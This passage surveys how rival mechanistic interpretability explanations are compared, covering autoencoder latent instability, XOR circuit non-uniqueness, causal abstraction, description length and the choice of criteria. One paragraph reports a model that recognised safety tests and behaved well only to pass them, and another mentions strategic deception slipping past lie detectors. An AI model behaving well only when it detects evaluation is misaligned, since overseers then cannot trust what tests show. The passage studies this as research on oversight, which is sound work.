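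Adding more runs helped only slowly, and with nine seeds, about 35 per cent of the latents in a typical dictionary still appeared in no other. Some of these were easy to interpret. For example, one responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its explanation scored 0.865 out of 1 in an automated test. The latent paired with it in the other dictionary had a similarity of only 0.10 and responded to characters inside longer words. A clear label is therefore no evidence that another run would find the same latent.

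The overlap rose with longer training and fell with larger dictionaries. Earlier studies of GPT-2, which used smaller dictionaries and the ReLU design with a sparsity penalty, had found that more than 90 per cent of latents were shared. Paulo and Belrose also found more overlap with that design than with the newer TopK design, which keeps only a fixed number of the strongest latents.

Dictionaries with low overlap don't necessarily contradict each other. Suppose one run finds the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), while another finds (0.67, 0.67, −0.33), (0.67, −0.33, 0.67) and (−0.33, 0.67, 0.67). No direction in one run has a similarity above 0.67 with any direction in the other, so none count as shared under the 0.7 threshold. But the two sets are different axes for the same space. Each dictionary rebuilds the activation (1, 1, 1) by using all of its directions at strength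 1, with the same sparsity penalty.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found evidence that this happens in real models. They trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 and recorded how often each latent in one run had a close match in the others. Many latents reappeared in nearly every run, and a smaller group reappeared in almost none. They then removed some stable latents and, in a separate test, four times as many unstable ones, because those are active less often. Removing the unstable latents did much less damage to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions.

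Individual unstable latents changed from run to run, but together they covered much the same region of activation space. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced the effect in synthetic data, where the autoencoders recovered the right region but not the individual features that had generated the data. In GPT-2, however, the region's effective dimension is about 60 per cent of the layer's, so knowing that a latent lies in this region doesn't narrow down its location much.

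Much of the difference between dictionaries trained from different seeds may therefore be a choice of axes. Two researchers can offer different dictionaries as convenient descriptions without conflict, but they do conflict if each claims that the network computes with exactly the directions in their own dictionary. Training another autoencoder can't show which of them is right. Paulo and Belrose recommend claiming only that a dictionary is a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of activation space.

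### A real conflict

XOR returns 1 if exactly one of its two inputs, A and B, is 1. A network could compute it in several ways. One algorithm computes OR (at least one input is 1) and NAND (the inputs are not both 1), then returns 1 if both results are 1. Another algorithm computes "A but not B" and "B but not A", then returns 1 if either result is 1.

Suppose two researchers study the same small network and agree that a certain neuron carries the algorithm's first intermediate result. One says this result is OR, and the other says it is "A but not B". Both explain the same behaviour in precisely defined terms, and both algorithms give the correct output for every input.

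Researchers can decide between them with an interchange intervention. They run the network on the input (1, 1) and record the neuron's activation. Then they run it on (0, 0), but replace the neuron's activation with the recorded one and let the rest of the network continue.

| Proposed algorithm | First result, copied from (1, 1) | Second result, from (0, 0) | Predicted output |
|---|---|---|---|
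| OR, NAND | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A but not B, B but not A | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the network outputs 1, the second explanation is wrong about this neuron, and if it outputs 0, the first is wrong. Choosing between the explanations is harder when the researchers place their intermediate results in different neurons, because each researcher can then run a separate experiment and get the answer they predicted.

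### Causal abstraction

The XOR experiment checks a single prediction. Causal abstraction is the formal condition that all such predictions hold. When it is met, the simple algorithm is a true high-level account of the network. The account needs a map from the network's states to the values of the algorithm's variables. For instance, the map might translate activations above 0.5 in one neuron as "OR is 1".

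Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, set out the condition in two parts. Every state of the algorithm must correspond to some state of the network, so that the algorithm has no idle parts. Every permitted intervention on the algorithm must also have a matching intervention on the network with the same effect. In practice, researchers usually test only values that real inputs produce. For inputs x and x′ and each intermediate variable V, they check that

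output of the network on x, with its version of V copied from x′ = output of the algorithm on x, with V copied from x′

Researchers also copy several variables at once, each from its own input. Interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of trials in which the two outputs match. An accuracy of 100 per cent on a sample of inputs is evidence for causal abstraction, though other inputs might reveal a failure.

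### Counting the explanations of a small network

In statistics, a model is identifiable if the data and assumptions determine its parameters uniquely. By analogy, an explanation is identifiable if it is the only one that satisfies the criteria. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether the criteria of mechanistic interpretability pick out a single explanation. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR. It was small enough for them to list every possible circuit.

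They began by looking for circuits and then interpreting them. For each candidate, they removed all other neurons and connections and ran what was left as a separate network. Eighty-five circuits met the criterion of zero circuit error, meaning that they always gave the same answer as the full network.

They then tried to label every neuron in these circuits as a logic gate. The table shows why a neuron can have more than one label.

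| Inputs A, B | Activation |
|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0.1 |
| 0, 1 | 0.4 |
| 1, 0 | 0.6 |
| 1, 1 | 0.9 |

This neuron computes OR if activations above 0.2 count as 1. With a cutoff of 0.5 it copies A, and with a cutoff of 0.8 it computes AND. The consistency criterion requires the labels in one layer to determine the labels in the next, which rules out some combinations. Each circuit still had 536 valid interpretations on average, for a total of 45,543 across all circuits. This is an undercount because the search didn't cover gates spread over several neurons.

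Méloux and colleagues also worked in the other direction, starting from the two XOR algorithms described above and searching the network for neurons that could carry the intermediate results. They found 159 mappings with an interchange intervention accuracy of 100 per cent, including at least one for each algorithm.

Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect mappings from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2 per cent had exactly one mapping. Training the same network to compute several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to four gates.

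It isn't clear how far this applies to language models. They perform many tasks at once, which might allow fewer alternatives, but they are also vastly larger. Méloux and colleagues tested a bigger network, which distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. Any valid circuit for the earlier layers could continue through each of these. Méloux and colleagues argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale should show why.

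The totals may overstate the conflict. Méloux and colleagues call two explanations incompatible if they have the same goal and use the same strategy but propose different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. Explanations that differ only in location can both be right. For example, if a network carries the result of OR through two layers, overwriting it in either layer has the predicted effect. But if a neuron is an OR gate in one interpretation and an AND gate in another, a researcher can't use consistency to choose between them.

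### The objection from unrestricted maps

The strength of causal abstraction as a criterion depends on the maps that researchers allow, although it looks stronger because it requires interventions to succeed. A variable might be spread over many neurons, so a common method first learns an alignment map, which turns a layer's activation into a new list of numbers of the same length. The researcher swaps some of these numbers between two inputs and then reverses the map to get back to an activation. The map is usually linear, which here amounts to choosing new axes. This restriction comes from the linear representation hypothesis, and the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require it.

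Sutter and colleagues proved that without such a restriction, any algorithm that solves a task counts as an abstraction of any network that solves it. The proof has five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed, as all finite texts can.
- Different inputs always produce different activations in every layer.
- Some activation in each layer can produce any desired output.
- The network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.
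- The network solves the task.

The assumptions about activations help explain why the result holds. If every input produces a unique activation, that activation identifies the input, and a sufficiently complicated map can convert it into the value the algorithm would have computed. After the swap, the map can supply an activation that makes the network give the required answer. The map then performs the algorithm's computation, regardless of the network's own method.

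The theorem shows only that such a map exists, so Sutter and colleagues also tried to learn one. Their language task used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right continuation is "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the giver was named first or second, and the algorithm answers with the other person's name. Copying in this variable's value from a sentence where the giver is named first changes the algorithm's answer to "Kristi".

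Pythia models with random weights reached 100 per cent accuracy on these interventions when the map was non-linear, although untrained models can't do the task. The smallest Pythia models could also be aligned with the algorithm, even though they never learn the task. A linear map came close to perfect accuracy only when the 410-million-parameter model was fully trained. Success therefore provides some evidence about what training produced if the map is linear, but almost none if the map is among the most powerful.

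Powerful maps sometimes failed. In another task, a small network had to compare two pairs of inputs, and one proposed algorithm copied the first input before computing the answer. Its accuracy stayed around 50 per cent with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues think the non-linear map was still too small. This explanation is consistent with a theorem that guarantees a map exists but not that it can be learned.

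Researchers who use only linear maps will miss information that a network stores nonlinearly, but those who allow any map can confirm that the network implements almost any algorithm. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled compromise. Research on probes faced the same difficulty.

### When two explanations count as one

Counting explanations also requires a rule for when two are the same. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) call two explanations equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. They also devised a test for comparing two networks without first working out what either is doing.

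The test makes variants of each network by changing parts that don't contribute to the behaviour, so the variants should have the same explanation as the original. It then measures how well a linear map converts the activations of one network into those of another. A pair of networks scores close to 1 if a network resembles its own variants no more closely than it resembles the other network, and close to 0 if its own variants are always closer.

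Sun and Toneva first applied the test to cases where they knew the answer. They wrote six algorithms that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 once. Four of the algorithms sort the list and check the result, and two count duplicates. They built each algorithm into a network and made 100 variants. Pairs of networks with the same algorithm scored high. Pairs with different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43, which makes sense because those algorithms follow the same plan and differ in detail. Pairs that combined a sorting algorithm with a counting algorithm averaged only 0.01.

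Sun and Toneva then tested language models on sentences like the one about the mango. Pairs of models within the GPT-2 family had an average similarity score of 0.73, and pairs within the Pythia family averaged 0.92. Pairs with one model from each family averaged 0.13. Earlier researchers had divided the models in the same way by studying their circuits. A few pairs from different families scored higher than expected, and Sun and Toneva aren't sure why.

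Sun and Toneva used circuits that other researchers had identified to make variants of the language models. If many circuits fit the same behaviour, choosing different ones might have led to different variants and scores. Their measure also compares activations through linear maps, so it could miss a similarity that only a non-linear map reveals.

Whether two explanations are equivalent also depends on how much detail they include. If an explanation specifies only the output for each input, every network with the same outputs implements it, but if it lists every weight, only an identical network does. For example, sorting in ascending order and sorting in descending order count as the same explanation if the plan is described as "sort, then check", but not if the description includes the order. Anyone who claims that two frameworks have reached the same explanation should therefore say at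 what level of detail they agree.

### When both explanations can stand

Non-uniqueness is a good reason to keep two explanations if they agree about every intervention that both cover. Méloux and colleagues compare this with the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which assume different underlying entities but make identical predictions, so a physicist can use whichever is more convenient.

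Explanations can also be compatible because they describe different levels. One neuroscientist may treat a neuron's firing as a step in a mechanism, while another explains it by the opening of ion channels. Williams and colleagues argue from such cases that researchers should stop looking for one true decomposition of a network and judge each decomposition by what it helps them understand, predict or change. This argument doesn't reconcile most of the explanations of the XOR network, however, because Méloux and colleagues fixed both the behaviour and the type of explanation. An OR label and an AND label for the same neuron therefore conflict.

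Many explanations may also pass because the criterion is too weak. As with saliency maps and probes, a reviewer can check this by asking the researchers to apply their method to a network with random weights or to one that can't do the task.

Researchers who find a circuit that works on its own should also test it in the intact network. Méloux and colleagues recommend requiring a causal reason for leaving components out of an explanation. A researcher can change the neurons outside the circuit and see whether the output changes. If it does, the circuit doesn't fully explain how the network computes the answer, even if it can compute the answer alone. Choosing the smallest circuit doesn't replace this test, and in Méloux and colleagues' experiments, simplicity didn't single out one explanation.

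If several explanations survive, whether one is good enough depends on what it will be used for. An engineer who wants to switch off a behaviour can use any explanation that identifies a reliable way to do it. An auditor who wants to certify that the hiring model doesn't use gender needs to rule out the other explanations, because one of them may include a route from gender to the recommendation.

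## Choosing the criteria for comparison

The engineer and the auditor choose different explanations because they have different purposes. Researchers who share a purpose can also disagree. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) mention two published explanations of the same model that both looked valid but proposed contradictory mechanisms. They argue that without agreed criteria, researchers can only suspend judgement or follow their own preferences.

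### Kuhn's five values

The best-known list of criteria comes from Kuhn's 1977 essay "Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice". According to Kuhn, a good theory is accurate (it agrees with observations), consistent (with itself and with other accepted theories), broad in scope (it explains more than it was designed to), simple, and fruitful (it leads to new findings). He thought scientists on both sides of a revolution share these values but can still choose differently, because the values are vague and sometimes conflict.

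Simplicity, for example, is a vague criterion. Copernicus needed fewer circles than Ptolemy to explain why planets sometimes seem to move backwards, so his system was simpler in that respect. But an astronomer who wanted to calculate a planet's position had to do about as much work with either system.

Accuracy and simplicity can conflict. Suppose one circuit has 200 parts and reproduces 95 per cent of a model's answers, while another has 6 parts and reproduces 80 per cent. Two reviewers who value both criteria may rank these circuits differently without either being wrong. Kuhn concluded that such values influence a choice but don't dictate it.

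### The Explanatory Virtues Framework

Ayonrinde and Jaburi tried to make such criteria exact enough to compare interpretability methods. They distinguish what researchers value from what researchers should value, and call a property a virtue only if it makes an explanation more likely to be true. They consider an explanation's virtues only if it is mechanistic, which means that it must be about the network itself, refer to things that exist inside it, trace a causal chain step by step, and make falsifiable predictions.

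They take the virtues from four accounts of scientific explanation:

| Account | What makes an explanation better | Main virtues |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | It makes the observations more probable, or was more probable to begin with | Accuracy, precision, prior probability, unification |
| Kuhnian | It does well on Kuhn's five values | Consistency, simplicity, fruitfulness |
| Deutschian, after the physicist David Deutsch | It makes risky predictions and resists adjustment | Falsifiability, being hard to vary |
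| Nomological, after the philosophers Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim | It appeals to general laws | Lawfulness |

On the Bayesian account, accuracy is the probability that an explanation gives to what researchers observed. Part of accuracy is co-explanation, which measures how well the explanation connects separate observations:

co-explanation = log₂ (probability of all observations together ÷ product of their separate probabilities)

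Suppose a bilingual chatbot answers two questions in French. One explanation is that it picks a language at random for each answer. Each French answer then has a probability of 1/2 and the pair has a probability of 1/4, so co-explanation is log₂ 1 = 0. Another explanation is that it picks one language at random for the whole conversation. Each French answer still has a probability of 1/2, but so does the pair, so co-explanation is log₂ 2 = 1. Precision and unification are the corresponding averages over the data that the explanation predicts, so researchers can calculate them before observing anything.

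Ayonrinde and Jaburi treat accuracy like performance on training data and fruitfulness like performance on test data. Accuracy measures how well an explanation fits the data its authors had, and fruitfulness measures how well it fits data they hadn't seen. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also count usefulness on practical tasks as a kind of fruitfulness.

An explanation is hard to vary if no small edit to it would increase log(accuracy) − complexity. An explanation fails this test if deleting part of it would not reduce its accuracy, because the deletion would make it simpler.

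A lawful explanation relies on statements that are true by more than coincidence. "All gases expand when heated under constant pressure" is a law. By contrast, "All members of the Greensbury School Board for 1964 are bald" might be true, but it would not explain anything about the next member. Interpretability has few candidate laws, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare researchers who catalogue a model's features to a biologist who names beetles without learning how they evolved.

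They then rated four methods on the virtues each one encourages, so a particular explanation may be better or worse than its method's rating implies.

| Method | Strengths | Weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Clustering, which sorts inputs or activations into groups and treats each group alike | Testable; fewer groups make it simpler | Gives no causal chain; outliers may spoil its predictions |
| Sparse autoencoders | Accuracy, simplicity and tests on new data | Easy to vary, since some latents barely affect the output and researchers can always enlarge the dictionary |
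| Circuits | Testable; faithful under interventions | Little connection between circuits for related tasks; no general laws |
| Compact proofs | Accuracy, simplicity and precise predictions | Nobody knows how to apply them to much larger models |

Compact proofs test explanations that other methods produce. The researcher uses the explanation to write a program that proves a minimum accuracy for the model. Running the model on every input gives the exact accuracy and requires no understanding of the model, but it takes a great deal of computation. If the researcher has shown that the model ignores word order, the program can check three different words once instead of in all six orders. A good explanation therefore makes the proof shorter while keeping the proven minimum close to the model's real accuracy.

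A reviewer shouldn't simply count an explanation's virtues. Ayonrinde and Jaburi show why with a full record of a network's calculations. By their assessment, it has seven of the fourteen virtues in their rubric, including accuracy and falsifiability, but it is a bad explanation because it simplifies nothing. They consider simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary the most important virtues. Some virtues also overlap. Co-explanation is part of accuracy, for example, so a reviewer who gives a point for each counts the same strength twice.

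The ratings are also the judgement of two people with a stake in the field. Jaburi has co-written work on compact proofs, which the framework favours, and Ayonrinde has co-written work on an autoencoder variant that it praises. Before relying on the ratings, a reviewer should have someone else apply the rubric.

### Five measurable dimensions

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a review of mechanistic interpretability, describes earlier proposals such as Ayonrinde and Jaburi's as "largely conceptual". It proposes five dimensions, each with metrics researchers can calculate.

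| Dimension | Question | Example of a measure |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution faithfulness | Do the importance scores match the effects of interventions? | Correlation between scores and effects |
| Completeness | How much of the behaviour do the identified parts account for? | Share of performance that survives when reconstructions replace activations |
| Stability | Would another seed, setting or paraphrase give the same result? | Overlap between runs |
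| Causal validity | Are the parts necessary, sufficient and specific to this behaviour? | Performance with the parts switched off, and with everything else switched off |
| Human interpretability | Can people use the explanation? | How much better people predict the model with the explanation than without it |

Suppose a model answers 80 per cent of questions correctly. It answers 20 per cent correctly with a proposed circuit switched off, and 60 per cent correctly with everything except the circuit switched off. The circuit's necessity score is 1 − 20/80 = 0.75, and its sufficiency score is 60/80 = 0.75. The necessity score can be misleading because some networks compensate when a part is switched off. If a backup takes over whenever the circuit is off, performance might stay at 80 per cent and the necessity score would be 0, even though the model normally relies on the circuit.

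Both frameworks require causal evidence, and under both an explanation scores better if it accounts for more of the behaviour. Barez and colleagues treat stability as a separate dimension, while Ayonrinde and Jaburi mention agreement between runs only under consistency. Latents that appear with one random seed but not another would therefore count more clearly against an autoencoder under Barez and colleagues' five dimensions.

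The five dimensions don't include simplicity, unification or lawfulness. Without these, the record of every calculation in the network would do very well on completeness, sufficiency and stability. It would do badly on specificity, because switching off the whole network disrupts every behaviour, and on human interpretability, which Barez and colleagues call a bottleneck because studies with people are slow, expensive and subjective. Specificity counts against an explanation that includes parts used for other behaviours, but not against one that describes the right parts in needless detail. A team that skips the studies with people could easily overlook such detail.

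Barez and colleagues acknowledge that other metrics could be equally valid and that thresholds for success may lack a theoretical basis. They ask researchers to report all five dimensions, including unfavourable results, but don't give a rule for combining them.

### Minimum description length

Accuracy and simplicity are easier to combine if both have the same unit. The minimum description length principle measures them in bits, or binary digits. It says that the best explanation of some data is the one that minimises

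bits needed to state the explanation + bits needed to correct its mistakes

Suppose a lender's model has accepted or rejected 64 applicants, and someone wants to send all its decisions in the shortest possible message. The rule lengths in this example are invented.

| Explanation | Bits to state it | Mistakes | Bits to correct them | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A list of all 64 decisions | 64 | 0 | 0 | 64 |
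| One rule about income | 20 | 3 | 18 | 38 |
| Rules about income, debt and age | 50 | 0 | 0 | 50 |

Each correction takes 6 bits because six binary digits can identify any one of 64 applicants. The table leaves out the few bits needed to say how many corrections follow. The income rule has the lowest total because correcting its three mistakes takes fewer bits than stating the extra rules.

Counting bits can rank autoencoders differently from counting parts. Suppose one autoencoder uses 10 latents from a dictionary of 4,096 to describe an activation, and another uses 9 from a dictionary of 131,072. The second scores better on the usual sparsity measure because it uses fewer latents. But naming a latent takes 12 bits in the small dictionary and 17 in the large one, so the names take 120 bits in the first and 153 in the second. Ayonrinde and Jaburi report that training autoencoders to minimise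 description length avoids unwanted splitting of features into narrower ones and provides a principled way to choose the dictionary's size.

### Compositional interpretability

*From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) applies this principle to whole models. It represents a model as a diagram of boxes joined by wires, where each box performs a function and the wires carry the results. The mathematics comes from category theory, which studies how parts combine. An interpretation labels the boxes, and each label must fit both the box's place in the diagram and what the box does, so a box that detects animals can't be labelled "colour detector".

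In ordinary statistics, the data are noisy, so it makes sense to trade some accuracy for simplicity. A network's weights, by contrast, are known exactly. Gauderis and colleagues therefore set a minimum standard of faithfulness and look for the simplest explanation that meets it:

minimise the complexity of the explanation, provided that for every part, (difference between what the part does and what the explanation says it does) ≤ ε

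where the user chooses the tolerance ε. In the lending example, a user who tolerates three mistakes would choose the income rule. One who tolerates none would choose the longer set of rules, although its total is 12 bits higher. The condition also applies to every part, because an explanation can get all the outputs right and still misdescribe how the model produces them.

Gauderis and colleagues illustrate the search for simpler explanations with a model that takes 64 inputs and identifies one of two animals and one of two colours. They count 16 bits for each box or wire and 8 bits for each learned number.

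| Description | Boxes and wires | Learned numbers | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| One large box | 3 | 256 | 48 + 2,048 = 2,096 |
| A shared stage that feeds the animal and colour detectors | 10 | 208 | 160 + 1,664 = 1,824 |
| The same, but the shared stage feeds only the animal detector | 9 | 200 | 144 + 1,600 = 1,744 |

The last description removes a wire and the eight numbers that the colour detector used to read from it. That is faithful only if those numbers did not affect the result. If they didn't, the new diagram is shorter and also shows that the model handles colour separately.

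Gauderis and colleagues say that the exact number of bits assigned to each part of a diagram matters less than whether the total rises or falls. The last step lowers the total whatever values are used, because it only removes parts. But if each box or wire took 80 bits, the single large box would take 2,288 bits and the last description 2,320, so the comparison would favor the least informative diagram. Anyone who compares frameworks by description length should therefore report the values they assign and try others.

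The count also leaves out how hard each box is for a person to understand. Gauderis and colleagues treat this difficulty as a separate quantity that depends on the reader. Rewriting a model improves its explanation only if the bits saved at least offset any increase in difficulty. Researchers have made more progress in shortening diagrams than in measuring this difficulty.

### Why a short description should be a true one

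Preferring short explanations amounts to assuming that they are more likely to be true. In an efficient code, something with probability p takes −log₂ p bits, so each extra bit halves the probability. An explanation 10 bits shorter than its rival is therefore treated as 1,024 times more probable before anyone looks at the evidence. The choice of code determines which explanations are short, so it also affects which ones receive this advantage.

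Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that assumption and cite the philosopher Richard Swinburne, who argued that simplicity is evidence of truth. Interpretability research on compact proofs gives the assumption some support, since faithful explanations have led to shorter proofs and tighter bounds, though only for small models.

Gauderis and colleagues connect short descriptions to human understanding through a conjecture from another 2025 paper, by Ayonrinde and Jaburi, that people can understand most of the important behaviour of a capable model. The patterns that help a model solve a task are often the ones people use, so a short description that keeps those patterns should be easy to understand. This argument only concerns whether people can understand the explanation, so the faithfulness condition has to ensure that it is true. Gauderis and colleagues say their formal results don't depend on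 the conjecture, and that the search for a shorter description will fail if a model has no simpler interpretation. But the search can also fail because the algorithm isn't good enough.

Networks of reasonable size can provably approximate any efficiently computable function by combining small functions of a few variables each. This is a reason to expect a compact description to exist, but the trained network may work differently.

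Redundancy is a serious problem for treating shorter explanations as truer. Suppose a network has a main circuit and a backup that takes over when the main one fails. A description that omits the backup is shorter and correct about every ordinary output, but wrong about what happens when someone switches off the main circuit. The longer description would score higher only if the measure of faithfulness included that intervention. Description length is therefore a reasonable way to choose between explanations that are correct about the same interventions, but a poor reason to reject one that is correct about more of them. It also may not single out one explanation, as Méloux and colleagues found with simplicity in their XOR networks.

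### Understanding and usefulness

Some researchers think usefulness is a better measure of progress than the quality of explanations. In late 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explained why Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind had stopped trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. The team now judges its work by proxy tasks, which are objective tests on today's models that stand in for what researchers want to achieve with future ones. One example is finding a goal that other researchers have hidden in a model.

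The argument comes partly from the team's experience with sparse autoencoders. During 2024 it measured progress by how well autoencoders reconstructed activations at a given level of sparsity. The reconstruction error fell, but the team couldn't tell how much more useful this made the autoencoders. It learned more by trying them on tasks. They did poorly on some, but were good at revealing unexpected things about a model. The team then gave this research lower priority.

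Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, gives an example from Anthropic. When the company tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misaligned behaviour, the rate had dropped to zero because the model had become much better at recognising tests and behaved well to pass them. Researchers compared a single pair of prompts to build a steering vector, a direction in activation space associated with recognising tests. When they subtracted it from the model's activations, misaligned behaviour appeared about 8 per cent of the time. They got this result without understanding most of what was happening inside the model.

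However, the 8 per cent is informative only if subtracting the vector removed the model's awareness of being tested, rather than causing the bad behaviour in some other way. Google DeepMind calls this a core difficulty of such work. The practical result therefore still depends on a claim about what the vector represents, and the researchers need evidence for that claim.

Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, defended the original aim in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He compares understanding a network to using a debugger, which shows a programmer what a program is doing at each step. Without one, the programmer has to print a few values and guess. Gao also expects future models to be very different from current ones. Someone who knows why a safety method works is more likely to foresee when it will fail.

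Gao thinks this work has good measures of progress. Researchers can replace a model's activations with ones predicted from the explanations of its features, or replace everything outside a circuit with average values, and see whether performance drops. Every existing method scores zero on the strictest measures, so he proposes starting with weaker ones and tightening them over time. As an example of progress, he compares a 2022 circuit of more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, to recent circuits of about half a dozen channels and neurons for behaviours of similar complexity. But the recent circuits come from new models that researchers trained to have sparse connections. Gao admits that this makes the comparison harder, and guesses that the technique could be extended to existing models.

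Commenters on the post disagreed about whether full understanding is possible. One argued that a person can't hold all the detail of a large model in mind, and that answering even one question with certainty would require showing that no hidden structure in the model changes the answer. The commenter added that if the ambitious camp settles for more reliable answers instead of certain ones, it's unclear how its aim differs from the pragmatic one. The commenter still wanted ambitious research to continue, partly because it may apply better to future systems.

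Another commenter supported Gao by arguing that pragmatic methods have a limit, because using a detector of bad behaviour to improve a model also encourages bad behaviour that the detector misses. A deeper understanding of the model might be harder to evade and might let developers correct the cause. Nobody has shown this yet, so the argument is a reason to fund ambitious work, but it doesn't establish that the work will succeed.

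The two camps agree on more than their names suggest. Google DeepMind accepts a falsifiable prediction about an intervention as a proxy task, so research aimed at understanding can meet its criterion. It also warns that a lie detector could pass a test by catching only explicit admissions such as "I should lie now" and then miss strategic deception. But Google DeepMind wants researchers to judge ambitious work by its results on tasks, while Gao would count a simpler and more faithful circuit as progress by itself.

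A reviewer can choose between these criteria by looking at what the researchers claim. If they claim to have built a better tool, the reviewer should compare it with the simplest alternative on the task. If they claim to have explained a mechanism, the reviewer should ask for interventions that could prove the explanation wrong. A steering vector can be a good tool even if nobody knows why it works, and a correct explanation of a tiny network may have no use yet. A funder who judged everything by tasks would favour methods such as prompting, which take little work because they don't look inside the model, and might stop supporting explanations before anyone could build on them.

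### Values built into the criteria

Criteria can also favour a framework because its supporters chose them, as happened when the field turned to large datasets after deep learning succeeded in the 2012 ImageNet contest. Dotan and Milli point out that one team had used deep learning to win four computer vision contests in the previous sixteen months, but those wins had much less effect on the field. They attribute the difference partly to dataset size. The 2010 ImageNet contest had about 1.46 million images, while its main predecessor had fewer than 20,000 that year.

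Reconstruction error at a given sparsity is a natural way to compare two autoencoders, but not to compare an autoencoder with a framework that splits up weights. A reviewer who requires this measure from every framework gives autoencoders an advantage before the comparison begins. The results of interventions are a fairer criterion because researchers can use either framework to predict them.

Dotan and Milli also argue that criteria can carry social values even when they look neutral. In an example they take from the philosopher Helen Longino, a biological theory that treats all humans as versions of a man counts as simpler than one that recognises several types, because it has fewer kinds of entity. Similarly, a short explanation of the hiring model might fit most applicants but leave out how the model treats a small group, because correcting a few mistakes takes few bits. An auditor should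 therefore measure faithfulness separately for the groups that matter.

Some criteria require more money or access than others. Dotan and Milli argue that judging models by what they achieve with enormous computing power favors large companies. Barez and colleagues say that testing all five of their dimensions may be too expensive for large studies. Proxy tasks on the newest models can also be difficult for outside researchers, who usually can't read or change the activations of a company's private model. A funder who requires these tests may need to pay for them or arrange access.

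### When the criteria disagree

Even fair criteria can fail to produce a ranking. In the following invented example, three criteria rank three frameworks, X, Y and Z.

| Criterion | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | X | Y | Z |
| Simplicity | Y | Z | X |
| Usefulness | Z | X | Y |

X beats Y on accuracy and usefulness. Y beats Z on accuracy and simplicity. Z beats X on simplicity and usefulness. Each framework therefore loses to another on two of the three criteria, so majority comparison produces no overall winner. A committee that compares X with Y first and then compares the winner with Z will choose Z. It will choose X if it starts with Y and Z, and Y if it starts with X and Z.

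The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that other ways of combining rankings have problems too. His theorem was about voters, but the philosopher Samir Okasha applied it to scientific criteria in *Theory Choice and Social Choice* (2011). Suppose we want a rule that turns the criteria's rankings into one overall ranking and meets four conditions:

- It works for every possible combination of rankings.
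- If every criterion puts X above Y, the overall ranking does too.
- The overall order of X and Y depends only on how the criteria rank those two.
- No single criterion always gets its way regardless of the others.

By Arrow's theorem, no rule can meet all four conditions when there are three or more options. Kuhn had said there is no single correct procedure for choosing between theories. Okasha concluded that, if the conditions are reasonable, there is no acceptable procedure at all.

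Arrow's theorem doesn't apply to a choice between only two frameworks, where majority rule among the criteria can't produce a circle. With three or more, one reply is that a rule needn't work for every combination of rankings. The philosopher Michael Morreau argued in 2015 that some criteria can rank the same theories in only one way. A theory's simplicity, for example, depends on what the theory says, so a rule needn't cover cases in which the same theory is more or less simple. This could let a rule escape the theorem, but it doesn't help a committee whose actual rankings form a circle.

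Another reply, which Okasha himself discussed and which goes back to the economist Amartya Sen, is to use measured scores. Rankings don't show whether X is slightly or vastly more accurate than Y. The following scores, also invented, match the rankings above:

| Criterion | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 9 | 8 | 3 |
| Simplicity | 4 | 9 | 5 |
| Usefulness | 6 | 5 | 7 |
| Total | 19 | 22 | 15 |

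Y now has the highest total, but adding the scores makes sense only if a point of accuracy is worth the same as a point of simplicity or usefulness. If usefulness were scored out of 100 instead of 10, the totals would be 73, 67 and 78, and Z would have the highest. Scores solve the problem only if the criteria have a common scale. Description length provides one for accuracy and simplicity, given an agreed code, but nobody has a conversion rate between bits and usefulness.

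A reviewer can also reject the condition that no single criterion always decides the ranking. Ranking by faithfulness and using the other criteria only to break ties avoids a circular ranking, but even a tiny lead in faithfulness would then outweigh everything else. A minimum standard, like the one Gauderis and colleagues use, is less extreme. If the committee requires an accuracy of at least 7, Z drops out. X then beats Y on two of the three criteria, but Y still has the higher total because of its large lead in simplicity. The committee should therefore decide whether, and how much, the size of a lead counts before it sees the results.

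## Testing rival frameworks on the same problems

After a committee settles its criteria, it still has to score the frameworks, and it can compare two scores only if both frameworks were tested on the same problem. Researchers can choose from four kinds of problem. They can study a system whose workings they already know, run a method on a network where it should find nothing, compare a method with simple alternatives on a practical task, or ask investigators to find something deliberately hidden in a model.

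### Systems whose workings are known

Researchers can check an explanation against the right answer if they study something people built. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) did this with the methods of neuroscience, using the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. Another team had photographed the chip and mapped its 3,510 transistors, so Jonas and Kording could simulate every transistor while the chip ran Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

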